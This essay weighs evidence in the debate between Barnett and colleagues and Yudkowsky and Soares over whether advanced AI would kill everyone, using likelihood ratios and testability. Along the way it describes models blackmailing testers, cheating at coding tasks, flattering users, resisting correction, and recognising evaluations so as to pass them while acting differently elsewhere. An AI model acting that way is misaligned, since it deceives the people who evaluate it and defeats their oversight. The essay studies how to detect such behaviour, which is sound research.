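These distinctions are useful in a public argument about whether advanced AI would kill everyone. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) criticises *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Barnett and his co-authors founded Mechanize, an AI company whose work, critics say, endangers the world. The book argues that AI systems trained by anything like current methods will end up with preferences very different from ours, and that once they are more powerful than people, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

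Barnett and colleagues argue that a theory of how training shapes a system's preferences should also make predictions about the systems that exist now. If it makes none, they regard it as "functionally unfalsifiable". They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand evidence from a hostile superintelligence. But they say that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee how easily developers would get language models to behave in a friendly way, and have explained each new result only afterwards.

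The book's conclusion would be false if somebody built such a system and everyone survived, so "unfalsifiable" is not quite the right word for it. In Carnap's terms, the conclusion is confirmable but not testable, because nobody can safely build the system to find out. The charge of unfalsifiability is stronger against the theory about preferences, since researchers can train models and see what they do.

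Much of the disagreement is about friendly behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that a model's assurances that it is friendly are very weak evidence, because developers trained it until it gave those assurances. Barnett and colleagues reply that we could dismiss anyone's good behaviour in this way. A colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might be generous or might be planning to poison everyone, but we don't take the second possibility seriously without specific evidence.

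The two cases differ in their auxiliary assumptions. We know that hardly any people who bring cookies to work are poisoners, and nobody has adjusted the colleague's brain until she produced cookies. If training would make a model talk in a friendly way whatever its preferences were, the talk has a likelihood ratio of 1, like a habitual remark about testing. Yudkowsky and Soares are therefore right that we can't take friendly talk at face value. But they also need a reason to think that training would produce friendly talk without producing the preferences it expresses. Barnett and colleagues deny that training would do this. They argue that it adjusts the whole network that produces behaviour, much as an upbringing shapes a person's moral views, so developers largely get what they train for.

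Barnett and colleagues also appeal to the number of conversations, since millions of people use these systems every day and rarely catch one plotting. Suppose that a model with good preferences behaves well in 99% of conversations and one with alien preferences in 98%. One good conversation would then favour good preferences by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.01, while one bad conversation would favour alien preferences by a ratio of 2, so it would be reasonable to give failures much more attention than successes, as Yudkowsky and Soares do. But about 70 good conversations would balance one bad one, and millions of conversations would soon show which preferences the model has.

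That argument works only if the two sorts of model behave differently in everyday conversations. If someone thinks there is an even chance that training makes the two behave identically there, no number of good conversations can give her a ratio above 2. The record is large, but much of it may repeat the same evidence about the same training. Conversations in which a model has something to gain from behaving badly, and little reason to expect discovery, would be much stronger evidence.

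The two sides also interpret failures differently. Yudkowsky and Soares list cases in which models blackmailed people in tests, cheated at coding tasks, flattered users or made antisemitic statements, and say a theory of "alien drives" predicts just this. Barnett and colleagues answer that all these behaviours are distinctly human, so a theory of "human drives" explains them better. But people have done almost everything, so the human theory could also accommodate nearly any failure. The list gives little support to either theory until supporters say which failures their theory makes more likely than the other does, and by how much.

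A reader who replied to the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to the demand for experimental evidence, arguing that some dangerous behaviour may not appear, or may be easy to correct, until systems are very capable. The reader also argued that if a person can find a way for a model to deceive its trainers, a more capable model might find it too. When researchers produce such behaviour in an experiment, the reader added, critics dismiss it as artificial, even though the experiment was only meant to show that the behaviour was possible.

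Theoretical arguments are useful even without experiments, because people can work out by reasoning alone what follows from a set of assumptions. If a system wants to avoid correction, understands when it is being tested and can behave well until the test is over, then good test results won't reveal this aim. But the assumptions still need support, because the argument doesn't show that training will produce such a system, or how likely that is. Researchers can study parts of that question now, for example by checking whether behaviour trained in one setting carries over to very different ones.

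Another reader thought the argument about alien preferences was irrelevant, because a superintelligent human with ordinary selfish preferences would also be dangerous. If so, evidence that models resemble people is less reassuring than Barnett and colleagues suggest. But this argument differs from the book's and would need its own evidence.

The hardest disagreement is over how much we can learn about later systems from today's. Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers can test their ideas only before a system is powerful enough to kill everyone, but that the ideas have to work afterwards, on the first try. Barnett and colleagues reply that power comes in degrees. They give the example of Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but could not take over the world. They argue that if AI systems pass through a similar stage, developers will be able to see and correct problems, as they did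 with successive language models.

Each side has to assume something about whether lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones. Tests on weak systems alone can't justify either assumption, but a series of them can provide some support. Before each new model comes out, researchers could use results from earlier models to predict how it will behave when it gains a new power, such as control of a company's payments. If the predictions keep succeeding as capabilities grow, the case for learning by trial and error gets stronger, while failures, especially once a model can recognise its tests, would make the warning about a sudden break more credible. Success would still leave some doubt about the first model able to overpower its makers, because all the earlier results would come from models that couldn't.

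For a similar reason, people can agree on the results of an evaluation and disagree about what those results mean. Suppose that a model refuses all of 1,000 dangerous requests. A model that is safe everywhere would do this, but so would one that recognises the test questions, passes them to a well-behaved part of itself and acts quite differently on everything else. The results alone can't distinguish the two, whether or not any current model is built the second way.

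Two testers might both start out 50% confident that the model is safe and agree that a safe model would certainly pass the test. The first thinks an unsafe model would have a 1% chance of recognising the test and passing it. If the model passes, the likelihood ratio for her is 100, and her confidence that it is safe rises to 99%. The second puts that chance at 90%, so his likelihood ratio is about 1.1 and his confidence rises only to 53%. Running the same 1,000 questions again would not bring their estimates closer, because a model that recognised the test the first time would recognise it again.

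They could test the assumption they disagree about by measuring how well the model tells these questions from real requests, and whether it acts differently when it thinks a request is real. If it can't tell them apart even when rewarded for doing so, the second tester should become more confident that it is safe. If it tells them apart easily and behaves worse when it thinks a request is real, the first tester should become much less confident. They should each write down their predictions beforehand, so that neither can claim afterwards to have predicted the result.
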